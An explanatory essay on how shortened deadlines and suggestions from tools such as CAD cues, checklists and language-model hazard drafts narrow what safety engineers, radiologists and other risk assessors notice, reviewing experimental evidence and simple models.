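# How speed and tool suggestions change what risk assessors notice and miss

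## What it means for an assessor's attention to narrow

Before anyone can judge how likely or serious a danger is, somebody has to think of it, and a danger that nobody thinks of gets no safeguard. The assessor, meaning whoever looks for risks or faults, may be a safety engineer, a radiologist, a code reviewer or an evaluator of AI models. Assessors have long worked to deadlines and from lists, but software increasingly supplies the list, and because it does so in minutes, managers have a reason to shorten the deadline too. Since at least the 1990s, psychologists have studied whether people who get this kind of help become worse at spotting what it leaves out.

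Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of work. The oldest is hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, carried out before any harm occurs. In fault tree analysis, which NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) teaches, engineers name one undesired event, such as the failure of a main engine, and reason backwards to the combinations of faults that could produce it. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team of specialists divides a design, usually of a process plant, into sections and asks how each could deviate from what the designers intended. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which also covers accidents in which no component fails and the harm comes from how the parts interact. Engineers have begun to use language models for the first pass of such work, and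 *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites trials of this for all three methods. The result is an AI draft, which is a list of hazards or a review that a language model writes and a person then checks or extends.

Radiologists and other trained readers do a similar job with medical images. For example, they read a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether to recall the patient for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on the image, and such marks or messages are called cues. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) explain that the cues are there to stop readers from overlooking an area. The reader still decides what the area shows.

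Code reviewers look for defects in a program, or in the document that specifies it, before the program goes into use. The newest of the four kinds of work is testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, before release. OpenAI, for example, has outside partners run independent evaluations in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, review its methods, and probe its models as subject experts. Some evaluators also use auditing agents, AI systems that probe another model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour and report what they find.

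### Suggested and unsuggested risks

A suggested risk is one that a list, a mark, a checklist or an AI draft shows the assessor. All other risks are unsuggested. For example, a cancer on a mammogram is unsuggested if computer-aided detection (CAD) places no cues on the image or places them only in the wrong spots. Attention narrows when suggestions make assessors less likely to detect unsuggested risks, whether the total they find rises, falls or stays the same.

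Narrowing is different from automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output and overlook whatever that output leaves out. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found the bias in both novices and experts; neither training nor instructions prevented it. The bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems the aid didn't flag, but only the misses are relevant to narrowing. Narrowing can also happen without any trust in the tool. An engineer who distrusts an AI draft may spend most of the day checking its items and have little time left to look for others. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60 to 70 percent of the effort in such reviews, but that figure is a guess from the general literature on automation, and nobody has measured it in safety engineering.

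Time compression means cutting the time allowed for an assessment without reducing its scope. For example, a hazard analysis that used to get 40 hours might get 24. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that evaluators of frontier models have in some cases had days instead of weeks.

### Ten risks, six of them suggested

An assessor given a shorter deadline and a tool that suggests risks may find fewer risks of every kind, more of the risks the tool suggests, or fewer of the risks it doesn't suggest. Only the last of these changes can be narrowing, and a single count of findings doesn't separate it from the other two.

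An invented example shows how they differ. A system has ten risks, and a tool suggests six of them. The table gives the average number of risks an assessor finds under four sets of conditions.

| Conditions | Of the six suggested | Of the four unsuggested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, full time (finds 50% and 50%) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| No tool, less time (40% and 40%) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Tool, full time, no narrowing (90% and 50%) | 5.4 | 2 | 7.4 |
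| Tool, full time, narrowing (90% and 25%) | 5.4 | 1 | 6.4 |

An assessor with less time and no tool finds fewer of the four risks that the tool would have left out, but suggestions play no part in that. An assessor who uses the tool without narrowing confirms nearly everything on its list and searches beyond the list as well as before. When attention does narrow, the assessor finds one unsuggested risk instead of two, but the total found still rises from 5 to 6.4. A manager who compares only the totals correctly sees an improvement but misses the drop in unsuggested finds.

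Whether that is a bad trade depends on which risks the assessor finds and which they miss. If all ten are equally serious, the assessor should use the tool. But if the six are familiar hazards that existing safeguards already cover, and the four are specific to this system, the extra 2.4 confirmations may be worth less than the one discovery lost.

Something like this seems to have happened in a British trial of CAD. Fifty readers judged the same 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, once with cues and once without. Taylor and colleagues, who ran the trial, found no significant difference in the share of cancers that readers recalled, but this average hides two opposite effects. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data, sorting the cancers by difficulty (the fraction of readers who missed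 each one without CAD) and the readers by skill (the share of cancers they recalled, minus the share of healthy cases they recalled by mistake). When the 44 less skilled readers judged the 45 easier cancers, most of which CAD had detected, cues raised the chance of a correct recall by 0.016. When the six most skilled readers judged the 15 difficult cancers, cues lowered it by 0.145, about nine times as much. This amounts to about 32 more correct recalls over the first group's 1,980 readings and about 13 fewer over the second group's 90.

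This result is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and the researchers split the readers into groups of 44 and 6 after seeing the data. Selecting the best readers by their unaided scores also risks including some who did well without CAD by chance and would have done worse the second time anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues considered this and thought it did not drive the result, but six readers is a small sample. The difficult cancers were also not exactly the ones CAD left unmarked, although it had failed to mark most of them correctly.

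In any field, a tool is likely to miss the risks that people also find hard to spot. A low detection rate for unsuggested risks therefore does not show that the tool narrowed assessors' attention unless assessors have also been tested on the same risks without it. Alberdi and colleagues gave 20 readers a set of mammograms in which computer-aided detection (CAD) had failed to mark 20 of the 30 cancers correctly, and the readers recalled only 52 percent of the cancers on average. The missing cues might have misled them, or the cancers might have been too hard for anyone to see. To find out, the researchers showed the same images to 19 other readers without CAD. These readers recalled significantly more cancers, and the difference was largest for those CAD had failed to mark correctly. This suggests that CAD narrowed the first group's attention, although the two groups were different people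 and were not randomly assigned.

### The full set of risks is usually unknown

Filling in the column for unsuggested risks requires knowing all ten risks. Siddique defines the quality of a safety analysis as the share of all safety-critical issues that it identifies, but notes that nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis has found every failure that could lead to harm. New kinds of failure show up through incidents, often years later, and companies tend to keep their incident records private. NASA similarly warns that the faults in a fault tree "are not exhaustive" and cover only what the analyst judged realistic.

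The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how hard it is to find the gaps in a finished analysis by reading it. According to Leveson and Thomas, sensors on the landing legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Such noise was normal, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. Because no component had failed, a reviewer could have read a complete list of component failures without learning that this hazard was missing.

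Experimenters get round the problem by planting flaws and measuring the share found. Mammograms with a known outcome serve the same purpose, since a biopsy or a clear result at the next screening settles whether there was a cancer to find. Hazard analysts can sometimes use a real accident that they hide from the people doing the analysis. Leveson and Thomas report comparisons of this kind in which only STPA, their own method, found the cause. All these checks cover only risks that somebody already knows about. For example, a researcher who plants twelve flaws in a program learns how many of them a reviewer catches, but not how many of the program's original flaws the reviewer misses.

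Software engineers have also tried to estimate how much is missing. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2000), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, borrow a method that biologists use to count animals. Two inspectors read the same document separately. If one finds *n₁* defects, the other finds *n₂*, and *m* defects appear on both lists, the simplest estimate of the total is

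*N* = *n₁* × *n₂* / *m*.

A large overlap between inspectors' findings implies that few defects remain. Briand and colleagues found that, on real inspections of requirements documents, defect estimates based on this overlap tend to be too low and are rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors.

Suggestions can make this worse. The simple formula assumes that all defects are equally easy to find, but a shared list makes some easy for both inspectors and leaves the rest hard. Take the ten risks again, with two assessors who work apart. Without the tool, each finds five, and about 2.5 appear on both lists. The formula correctly gives ten, so the pair, who have found 7.5 between them, can tell that about 2.5 are still missing. With the tool and narrowing, each finds 6.4, and about 5.1 appear on both lists. The formula gives eight, so the pair, who have found 7.7, would conclude that the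 job is almost done. In fact 2.3 risks remain, and the tool suggested almost none of them. Briand and colleagues recommend an estimator that lets defects differ in difficulty, which ought to reduce the error, but they found no estimator accurate enough with so few people.

An organisation that adopts a tool usually sees only the total and perhaps the hours saved. The finished document doesn't help much either, because, as Siddique notes, a table of failure modes that engineers reasoned through can look identical to one where they merely accepted an AI draft.

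### Speed and suggestions are separate causes

A short deadline can make an assessor miss things even without a tool, and a list of suggestions can draw attention away from other risks even when there is plenty of time. In workplaces, short deadlines and tool suggestions tend to occur together. Siddique describes a pattern in which managers see an AI produce a draft in minutes and shorten the schedule, then shorten it again because the loss of quality isn't visible in the output.

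Siddique's mathematical model nevertheless gives each cause its own term. Suppose an engineer working alone has an 85 percent chance of finding any given issue. If the AI draft omits that issue, the model multiplies the chance by 0.8 because the draft influences what the engineer considers relevant, by 0.3 because checking takes most of the effort, and by 0.7 because engineers drop some findings that the draft does not support. Time compression multiplies it by a further 0.6, which leaves a chance of about 9 percent. Siddique chose all of these values for illustration, so the result is not evidence about real engineers.

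It is hard to say how much each factor in Siddique's model contributes, because the answer depends on the order in which he applies them. He applies time compression last, and it lowers the expected share of issues found by only two percentage points, from 70 to 68 percent. By then the other factors have left very little to lose. If time compression came first, it would lower the share by twelve points, from about 95 percent to 83. Siddique also argues that a tight deadline strengthens the effects of the draft, because a hurried engineer relies more on checking and gives up sooner on a finding that the draft does not support. That is plausible, but his formula does not include it, because the three factors for the draft keep the same values whatever the deadline.

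Testing whether time pressure increases the influence of suggestions would require an experiment with four groups: full time and reduced time, each with and without suggestions. Most experimenters have varied only the time or only the suggestions. The British mammography trial compared readers with and without cues and did not set out to test a shorter session. A study that only shortens the deadline can show that people find less, but not whether a list of suggestions would have changed what they missed.

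## Risks missing from the list

Most suggestions reach the assessor as a list, and every list leaves something out. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice such omissions. They drew a fault tree for a car that fails to start, deleted some of its branches, and asked people how often each remaining branch was to blame. Every tree also had a catch-all branch, "all other problems". If people had noticed that the ignition branch was missing, they should have added its share of the blame to the catch-all, but they mostly did not.

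### A car that fails to start

The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. These branches contained more specific causes. The battery branch, for example, included corroded terminals, cold weather and lights left on with the motor off.

In the task described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), readers had to think of the millions of American drivers who start a car each day, and of faults serious enough to delay a trip by at least a minute. They then estimated how many of every 100 such delays each branch caused, and their answers had to add up to 100. The instructions warned that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

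Three groups of college students did the task, each with a different tree. Their average answers, in delays per 100, were as follows.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Battery, fuel and engine only (29) | Starting, ignition and mischief only (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
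| Ignition | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| All other problems, if the missing share had moved there | – | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39 of every 100 delays to the starting system, ignition and mischief combined, and 7.8 to "all other problems". Students who saw only the battery, fuel and engine branches should therefore have attributed the sum, 46.8, to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14. Only about six of the 39 delays from the missing branches were moved to that category, or 16 percent. Among students who saw only the starting, ignition and mischief branches, about 15 of 53 were moved, or 28 percent.

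If the 29 students had noticed no gap and had scaled up the four remaining figures to total 100, they would have given the battery 43.2, the fuel system 31.6, the engine 12.4 and the catch-all 12.8. Their actual answers were within about one point of these figures on every branch, which shows how completely they had forgotten what was left out. The 26 students whose tree had no battery did somewhat better. They gave the catch-all 22.7, while scaling would have given it 16.7, perhaps because a dead battery is hard to forget even when nobody mentions it.

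Slovic and colleagues report that the same thing happened in a second study. People who saw a shortened tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start at all, and leaving out half the causes didn't much change how complete people thought the diagram was. For a safety engineer, this is worse than getting the shares wrong, because the omissions make the car seem more reliable and are easy to miss.

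Experience helped less than one might hope. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years in the trade. Thirteen saw the full tree, and 16 saw one with only the battery, fuel and engine branches. Based on the first group's estimates, the catch-all should have risen to 44.1 for the second group, but it rose only to 21.5. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics "almost as insensitive" as lay people, which seems slightly harsh. The mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share into the catch-all and left the rest with the branches they saw. Students with the same tree moved 16 percent, although with so few mechanics the difference could be luck.

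These figures don't measure accuracy, because nobody counted real breakdowns. The answers from people who saw the short tree can only be checked against the answers from people who saw the full one. Even with the full tree, mechanics blamed the battery for 41 delays in 100, while students blamed it for 26. The short and full trees can still be compared without the true figures if the groups were otherwise alike, because then their beliefs about cars were the same and only the drawing differed.

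The way the tree was drawn also affected people's judgments when nothing was left out. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people gave the two together more weight than others had given the single branch. Adding detail, either throughout the tree or beneath some of its branches, had only small effects. The number of headings seems to matter more than the amount of detail under each. *Support Theory* (1994) developed this into a general account of how people judge probability, in which an event seems more likely when it is broken into named parts and less likely when its alternatives are. It also reports that the parts exceed the whole by more when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. The car task asked for counts out of 100, so engineers who assign probabilities to the branches of a fault tree may be more susceptible to the effect than the students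 were.

### Why the missing branches stay out of mind

A reader may give "all other problems" a low figure without having forgotten anything. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations, only one of which involves memory.

Availability may explain why people give "all other problems" a low figure. People judge a thing to be common if examples come to mind easily, and "all other problems" brings fewer examples to mind than "ignition" does. Ambiguity is another possible explanation. A reader whose tree has no ignition branch may think of a worn spark plug and file it under "other engine problems". If so, the reader has overlooked nothing, and the experiment exaggerates how much people miss. A third possibility is credibility, which would make the low figure almost sensible, because whoever drew the tree presumably knew about cars and would have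 listed anything important, so whatever is absent is probably minor.

Russo and Kolzow tested availability, ambiguity and credibility separately. They asked people to generate causes of a fault to isolate availability, and to sort causes into categories to reveal ambiguity. They also varied the cover story to change how credible the tree seemed. Availability was the general problem, and ambiguity added to it wherever the tree's designer could not separate the categories clearly. Credibility explained none of the effect, although people had clear expectations of what a believable fault tree looks like.

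The failure of the credibility explanation matters for anything a machine drafts. If readers underrated missing causes because they trusted the author, a warning about the author should correct the error. But if the missing causes just don't come to mind, a sceptical reader is nearly as likely to underrate them as a trusting one. This is only some reason to doubt that warnings are enough, because a cover story in a laboratory is a weak substitute for months of working with a tool.

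In the first of four experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were less biased than people who knew less, though they too failed to adjust fully for what the tree omitted. In another experiment, people who had to come up with more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to come up with fewer. Producing many reasons felt hard, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other problems existed. In the later experiments, this happened mainly among people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled.

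So telling novices to think of more things that could go wrong might make them more confident in their list. In hazard analysis, it could still be worth doing. Their estimate of what is missing may get worse, but they will have listed more causes, and a listed cause is more useful to the engineer than a good estimate for "other".

According to *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), availability and ambiguity cannot fully explain why people's judgments depend on how the possibilities are divided into categories. The paper proposes a rival explanation that does not involve memory, in which people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Its five studies found that the bias shrinks with knowledge of the subject, but that leading experts in decision analysis still have it.

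This explanation fits the experiments with split branches well, because two branches start with two shares. It only partly fits the shortened trees. With four branches, an equal share is 25 delays in 100. Someone who starts at 25 and moves part of the way towards the proper figure of 46.8 must end up between the two, but the students ended up at 14. All three groups with a shortened tree, including the mechanics, gave the catch-all less than a quarter. Something else also lowered their estimates, and the most obvious explanation is that little came to mind when people read the word "other".

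Both accounts suggest dividing "other" into named parts. These can be kinds of oversight, which an engineer can name without already knowing the particular faults. Slovic and colleagues describe several ways experts have missed a route to disaster, such as ignoring human error, failing to see how a system works as a whole, and overlooking failures that strike supposedly independent systems together. Their example of the last is the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables were not kept apart. An engineer could correctly list the five systems on separate branches and feel safer with each one. A heading such as "one event that disables several safeguards" would at least prompt the engineer to consider a fire like this. The researchers offered their list as a description of past mistakes and did not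 test it as a set of headings.

The car experiments don't directly show that a list narrows an assessor's search. They measured how much blame people assigned to unlisted causes, not whether people could find those causes, which is an assessor's job. Someone who attributes 14 of every 100 failures to the catch-all might still name the ignition if asked what else can go wrong. The main comparison also included nobody who started from a blank page, so it cannot show whether a short list is worse than none. It does show a plausible way for a search to end early, since an assessor who believes that about one failure in seven lies outside the list has less reason to keep looking than one who believes nearly half do.

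### Hazard lists written by language models

In the car experiment, the researchers knew what was missing because they had chosen the omissions. Omissions in an AI draft are unplanned, and the engineer who receives it has no fuller version to compare it with. Researchers have mostly studied this problem by assessing the quality of the drafts.

In an early trial from March 2023, Diemert and Weber used ChatGPT, then running GPT-3, to help with an STPA of a water heater (*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, 2023). They told the model in short sentences that the system had a tank, a heater, a thermometer, and a controller that switches the heater on. They also told it what counted as a dangerous event, such as water leaving the tank at more than 90 degrees Celsius. Then they asked, one controller action at a time, whether the action could cause the event if it came too early,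 came too late, stopped too soon, and so on.

The two researchers, both experienced in STPA, graded the 78 answers word by word. Fifty answers (64 percent) contained something correct and useful, 46 (59 percent) contained something incorrect, and many contained both. The 64 percent figure is generous because a single useful word was enough for an answer to count, though every answer that counted had at least 23 useful words.

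Answer quality fell as the heater grew more complicated. For the simplest version, the average answer had 70 useful words and about 16 incorrect ones. After the researchers added valves and a heat exchanger, the average answer had about 33 useful words and 42 incorrect ones. Even that version is very simple by the standards of industries that use STPA.

Later that year, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tried ChatGPT on two more realistic systems, an automatic emergency brake for cars and a scheme for managing demand on an electricity grid. They compared the results with STPAs that human experts had already published for both systems. They varied how closely the experts and the model worked together, from a single request at the start to repeated exchanges in both directions. They judged ChatGPT inadequate without human intervention,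 but concluded that with more interaction the combination may outperform experts alone. They found no significant effect of describing the system in more or less detail. This is compatible with the water heater result, because in that study the system itself became more complex.

They also tried prompts written specifically for STPA. ChatGPT's results were then more pertinent but tended to be "more conservative and less comprehensive". An engineer might well prefer such a draft, because having fewer irrelevant entries makes it quicker to check and more professional in appearance, but nothing about its tidy appearance would show that more is missing.

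In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and a version of Llama the same piping diagram and prompt, and had each write complete HAZOP worksheets, which ran to dozens of pages. All four models scored above 86 percent for similarity to a worksheet that experts had prepared. But when the researchers checked whether each scenario made sense, only 19 to 37 percent were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, and only about 13 of them would have been valid even at the highest of those rates.

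A worksheet can be 86 percent similar to an expert's and still be mostly wrong, because hazard worksheets repeat the same pumps, valves and phrases about high pressure. If "downstream" replaces "upstream" in a sentence about a blocked valve, nearly every word still matches the expert's, but the accident it describes is impossible. Anyone who judges drafts by how much they look like an expert's work, whether with a formula or by skimming, can miss such errors.

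Lee and colleagues also noticed that the safeguards the models proposed leaned heavily towards procedures, meaning things people must remember to do, such as carrying out inspections or following operating instructions. Engineers usually also want protection that works when people forget, like a relief valve that opens by itself. Each procedural safeguard may be reasonable on its own, so a checker who approves the entries one by one could pass all of them without seeing that the set relies too heavily on people remembering.

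The error rates in these studies come from older models. GPT-3 was already old when Diemert and Weber used it, and the HAZOP study, though published in February 2026, used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current models are far more capable, so the finding that two thirds of scenarios were invalid may not apply to them. Engineers have also kept refining the method. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) used worked examples and a series of prompts to guide a model through the analysis of a portable water plant. The difference between a bad entry and an absent one will still matter with newer models.

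### Wrong entries and missing entries

In one answer about the water heater, ChatGPT stated that the inflow valve "does not affect the temperature of the water" leaving the tank. This is false, since cold water coming in cools the tank. An engineer reading the answer can catch the error because the claim is written down and rejecting it takes only ordinary knowledge. Diemert and Weber suggest that such mistakes can be useful, because they sometimes reveal that the description of the system was vague.

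In preliminary runs, ChatGPT brought up dangers that nobody had asked about, including that the water in the tank might freeze. The researchers wanted to keep the analysis to the events they had defined, so they added the sentence "There are no more dangerous events" to the description. This was a reasonable choice for a controlled trial. But someone who read only the 78 answers could correct every mistake and finish with an accurate analysis that never mentions ice. The users had caused this omission themselves, and the sentence they added would probably not appear in the finished document.

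A checker can catch a wrong entry by evaluating it, but to catch a missing one they have to redo some of the original analysis without a prompt, while looking at a page full of other hazards. The car experiments suggest that people do this badly.

Qi and colleagues sort risks by whether the analyst knows of them and whether the model does. Some risks are well documented in standards and research papers, but an analyst may forget them during a particular job. A model trained on that literature can supply them, so an AI draft should widen the search here. Other risks are so new, or so specific to one system, that only the people who work on it know about them. A general model will tend to leave those out, so the reader is most needed where there is little published experience. If readers spend their attention on the entries already in the draft, they may miss the hazards that only they could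 have found.

A draft is hard to grade for omissions because nobody knows the full set of hazards. Fulford and colleagues rightly asked experts on the water plant to judge coverage as well as accuracy, but those experts could report only the gaps they thought of.

Better models should list fewer wrong scenarios and miss fewer hazards, but the reader will notice only the first improvement. An engineer who has to strike out two of every three scenarios is constantly reminded that the draft is unreliable, and may decide to start again from the diagram. When every line is right, the engineer gets no such reminder, even though some hazards may still be missing. Better drafts may therefore narrow the engineer's search for hazards more than worse ones do. This is a conjecture, and the studies of AI-written hazard analyses can't settle it because they evaluate the list and not its effect on the reader.

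Qi and colleagues come closest, since they had experts and the model work together. But they compared finished analyses, in which what the model adds can hide what it leads the experts to overlook, as in the example of the ten risks. Such a comparison would not reveal the loss that Siddique assumes in the "competence shadow" model.

The method from 1978 would separate the two. An experimenter could take a system that specialists have already analysed in depth, have a model draft a hazard list for it, and delete several serious hazards from the draft. Some engineers would receive the shortened draft and others only the diagrams, and all would have the same amount of time to list the hazards they could find. If the engineers with only the diagrams found the deleted hazards more often, the draft would have narrowed the other group's search. The experimenter could also ask each engineer at the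 end how many hazards they think are still missing, since that is close to what the mechanics were judging when they filled in the line for "all other problems".

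## What less time does to a search

A mechanic who thinks the list leaves out few causes has little reason to look for others. People also stop searching because they get bored, keep finding nothing or reach a deadline. How much more a searcher misses under a shorter deadline therefore depends partly on when they would have stopped without one.

### When searchers give up

Anyone looking for something that may not be there has to decide when to stop. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes this as weighing the time saved by stopping against the risk of missing the target, as when someone hunting for car keys gives up on one room and tries the next. Psychologists call this stopping point the quitting threshold. In a laboratory, people adjust how long they look when they are told after each image whether they missed something, but an engineer who overlooks a hazard may not find out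 for years.

Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, asked how people decide when to stop searching if they get no such feedback. They suspected that people judge by how long their successful searches take. To test this, they tracked people's eyes and added a target near where the person was looking at a chosen moment. This let them control how long it took to find the target without changing the images. The average time to find a target affected how long people searched images that had none.

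This may matter for assessors who start from suggestions. An engineer who gets several genuine hazards from a list in the first five minutes could come to expect hazards to turn up quickly, and so assume the job is done after fifteen minutes without a new one. This is an extrapolation, because the people in these experiments had no list. *Satisfaction of search* lends it some support, with evidence that people stop looking too early once they have found a first target.

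People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target that appeared in 50, 10 or 1 percent of trials. As the target became rarer, the share that people missed rose from 7 to 16 to 30 percent. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Kunar sets out two reasons for it. First, people lower their quitting threshold and answer before they have looked properly. Eye-tracking supports this, because people searching for rare targets make fewer eye movements and more often never look at the target. Second, people want more evidence before they report anything, so they may look straight at a target and dismiss it.

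The effect may still apply to hazard analysts, who nearly always find something, because people also respond to how rare each kind of target is. An engineer who finds hazards every week may meet a particular kind only once in a career. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Thirty of the items appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, and players spotted these on only 27 percent of occasions. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time.

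The experiments in *How did I miss that?* are closer to the situation of an assessor with a list. People searched for specific items and, at the same time, for anything in a broad category, much as a radiologist checks for a suspected disease while watching for anything else that is wrong. When only one target in five was from the broad category, people missed 37.5 percent of those targets and 5 percent of the specific ones. The difference disappeared when broad targets were four times as common as specific ones, so the vagueness of the instruction can't explain it alone. If an assessor's list is good, the risks outside it are likely to be both vaguely defined and rare.

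Early stopping may not be the main cause of these misses, though. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10 percent of the images for some people and 50 percent for others. After a quarter of the images, people reported whether they had just been thinking about the task. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for that, the target's rarity did little to help predict misses. The researchers don't rule out a separate effect of rarity, because some of their statistical comparisons were close and much earlier work suggests there is one. People also took slightly longer over images without a T when their minds had wandered, so a longer search isn't necessarily more careful.

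Extra time may not restore attention that has drifted. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, making people respond more slowly did not help. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. Deadlines don't explain every missed rare target, but these results don't show that speeding people up is harmless.

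### Reading scans at twice the speed

In a pilot study published in 2015, five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal pace and 12 others of similar difficulty twice as fast. (A CT scan is a set of X-ray images that show the body in slices.) They made 16 major misses in 60 scans at the faster speed and 6 in 60 at normal speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but the test treated the readings as independent even though they all came from the same five people. Most deadlines also cut the available time by less than half.

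Stefan Lazic, a radiologist at a London teaching hospital, started from known errors and found no sign that speed had caused them (AuntMinnieEurope, *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, 2020). He took 27 CT scans and 30 X-rays on which a colleague had overlooked something. He paired each with an error-free scan that the same colleague had reported earlier, for a similar complaint and at about the same time of day. The CT scans with errors had taken an average of 25.8 minutes to report, compared with 25.0 for those without. The X-rays with errors had taken an average of 1.2 minutes, compared with 1.0.

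Lazic acknowledged that the samples were small, and the reporting times varied widely from scan to scan. A rough calculation shows that his CT figures are consistent with radiologists spending anywhere from eight minutes less to nearly ten minutes more on the scans with errors, and losing eight minutes out of 25 would be a serious cut. Scans for the same complaint can also differ greatly in how hard they are to read. If a hard scan needs 35 minutes and gets the usual 25, haste has contributed to the error even though the recorded time looks normal. The comparison shows that radiologists' errors in ordinary work don't come mainly from scans they visibly rushed, but given these limits, it doesn't contradict the pilot study.

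Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, used far more data. At two British hospitals, seven radiologists had read 5,191 CT scans of the bowel, looking for cancers and polyps, growths that can become cancers. Neither hospital routinely used CAD. The researchers estimated each radiologist's reading time from the scans he or she called normal, which excludes time spent measuring and describing polyps. Slower radiologists found more polyps, and each 16 percent increase in reading time went with a 1 percent increase in the detection rate. Their reports of polyps were about as likely to prove correct as those of faster colleagues, which suggests that they weren't just reporting more doubtful shapes.

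The effect was small, and the comparison included seven people who chose their own pace. Slow radiologists may be more conscientious in other ways. If so, ordering a fast one to slow down would achieve less than we would expect from the figures.

Detection also fell during the day. Doctors later confirmed polyps in 12.3 percent of patients whose scans were first in a radiologist's day, but in 7.6 percent of those whose scans came fifth or later. The decline was similar at both hospitals, although radiologists at one had sped up by the later scans, from about 20 minutes a scan to about 16, while those at the other kept the same pace. Tired readers can evidently miss more without reading any faster, so a minimum time per scan would not help much if the same person had to read eight in a row.

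### A simple model of a shorter search

The simplest assumption about a deadline is that people search less but in the same way. An invented example shows what that would look like. Suppose that the chance of having found a particular risk after *t* hours is

1 − e^(−λ*t*),

where λ measures how easy the risk is to find. This describes a search at a steady rate, in which an assessor who hasn't yet found the risk is as likely to come across it in the next minute as in any other. Take an easy risk with λ = 2 per hour and a hard one with λ = 0.5, and halve the time from one hour to 30 minutes.

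| Risk | Found in one hour | Found in half an hour | Fall relative to one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (λ = 2) | 86% | 63% | 27% |
| Hard (λ = 0.5) | 39% | 22% | 44% |

The chance of finding the easy risk falls by more percentage points, 23 against 17, but the chance of finding the hard one falls by a larger proportion. In general, halving the time multiplies the chance of finding a risk by 1/(1 + e^(−λ*t*/2)), where *t* is the full time. This factor is close to one for very easy risks and close to a half for very hard ones. An assessor finds most of the easy risks early, so the later minutes matter more for the hard ones.

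If there are equal numbers of easy and hard risks, hard risks make up 31 percent of the findings after an hour and 26 percent after half an hour. Their share falls even though the assessor in the model searches in the same way and only has less time. A shift towards easy findings is therefore weak evidence that haste has changed what an assessor pays attention to.

A shorter deadline does more harm to the search when the assessor has a list of suggestions, if checking the list takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose the assessor spends the first 20 minutes on the list, and the hard risk isn't on it. With an hour in total, 40 minutes remain, and the chance of finding the hard risk is 28 percent, down from 39 percent without the list. With half an hour, only ten minutes remain, and the chance is 8 percent, down from 22. The list therefore lowers the chance by just over a quarter under the long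 deadline and by nearly two thirds under the short one. This narrowing gets worse under time pressure even though the assessor trusts the tool no more than before. Siddique's model does not include this effect.

Real assessors may respond by checking the list faster, which would let more wrong entries through. They may also stop before their time runs out. The formula ignores people who would have given up after 25 minutes, who lose nothing when the hour is cut to half an hour.

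### What hurried people drop first

People may also search differently when time is short, giving up some things much sooner than others. *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior* (Easterbrook, 1959) is the usual starting point for this idea. "Cue" here means any piece of information, not a mark from CAD. Easterbrook proposed that emotional arousal, a state of heightened drive or tension, reduces the range of information that people and animals use, and that they drop the less relevant information first. The article reinterprets about 60 earlier studies rather than reporting new experiments. These range from studies of hungry rats learning tasks to studies of people who tracked a target while watching for signals off to the side. Dropping information can help when a task depends on a few central facts, but it does harm when the signs that matter are scattered.

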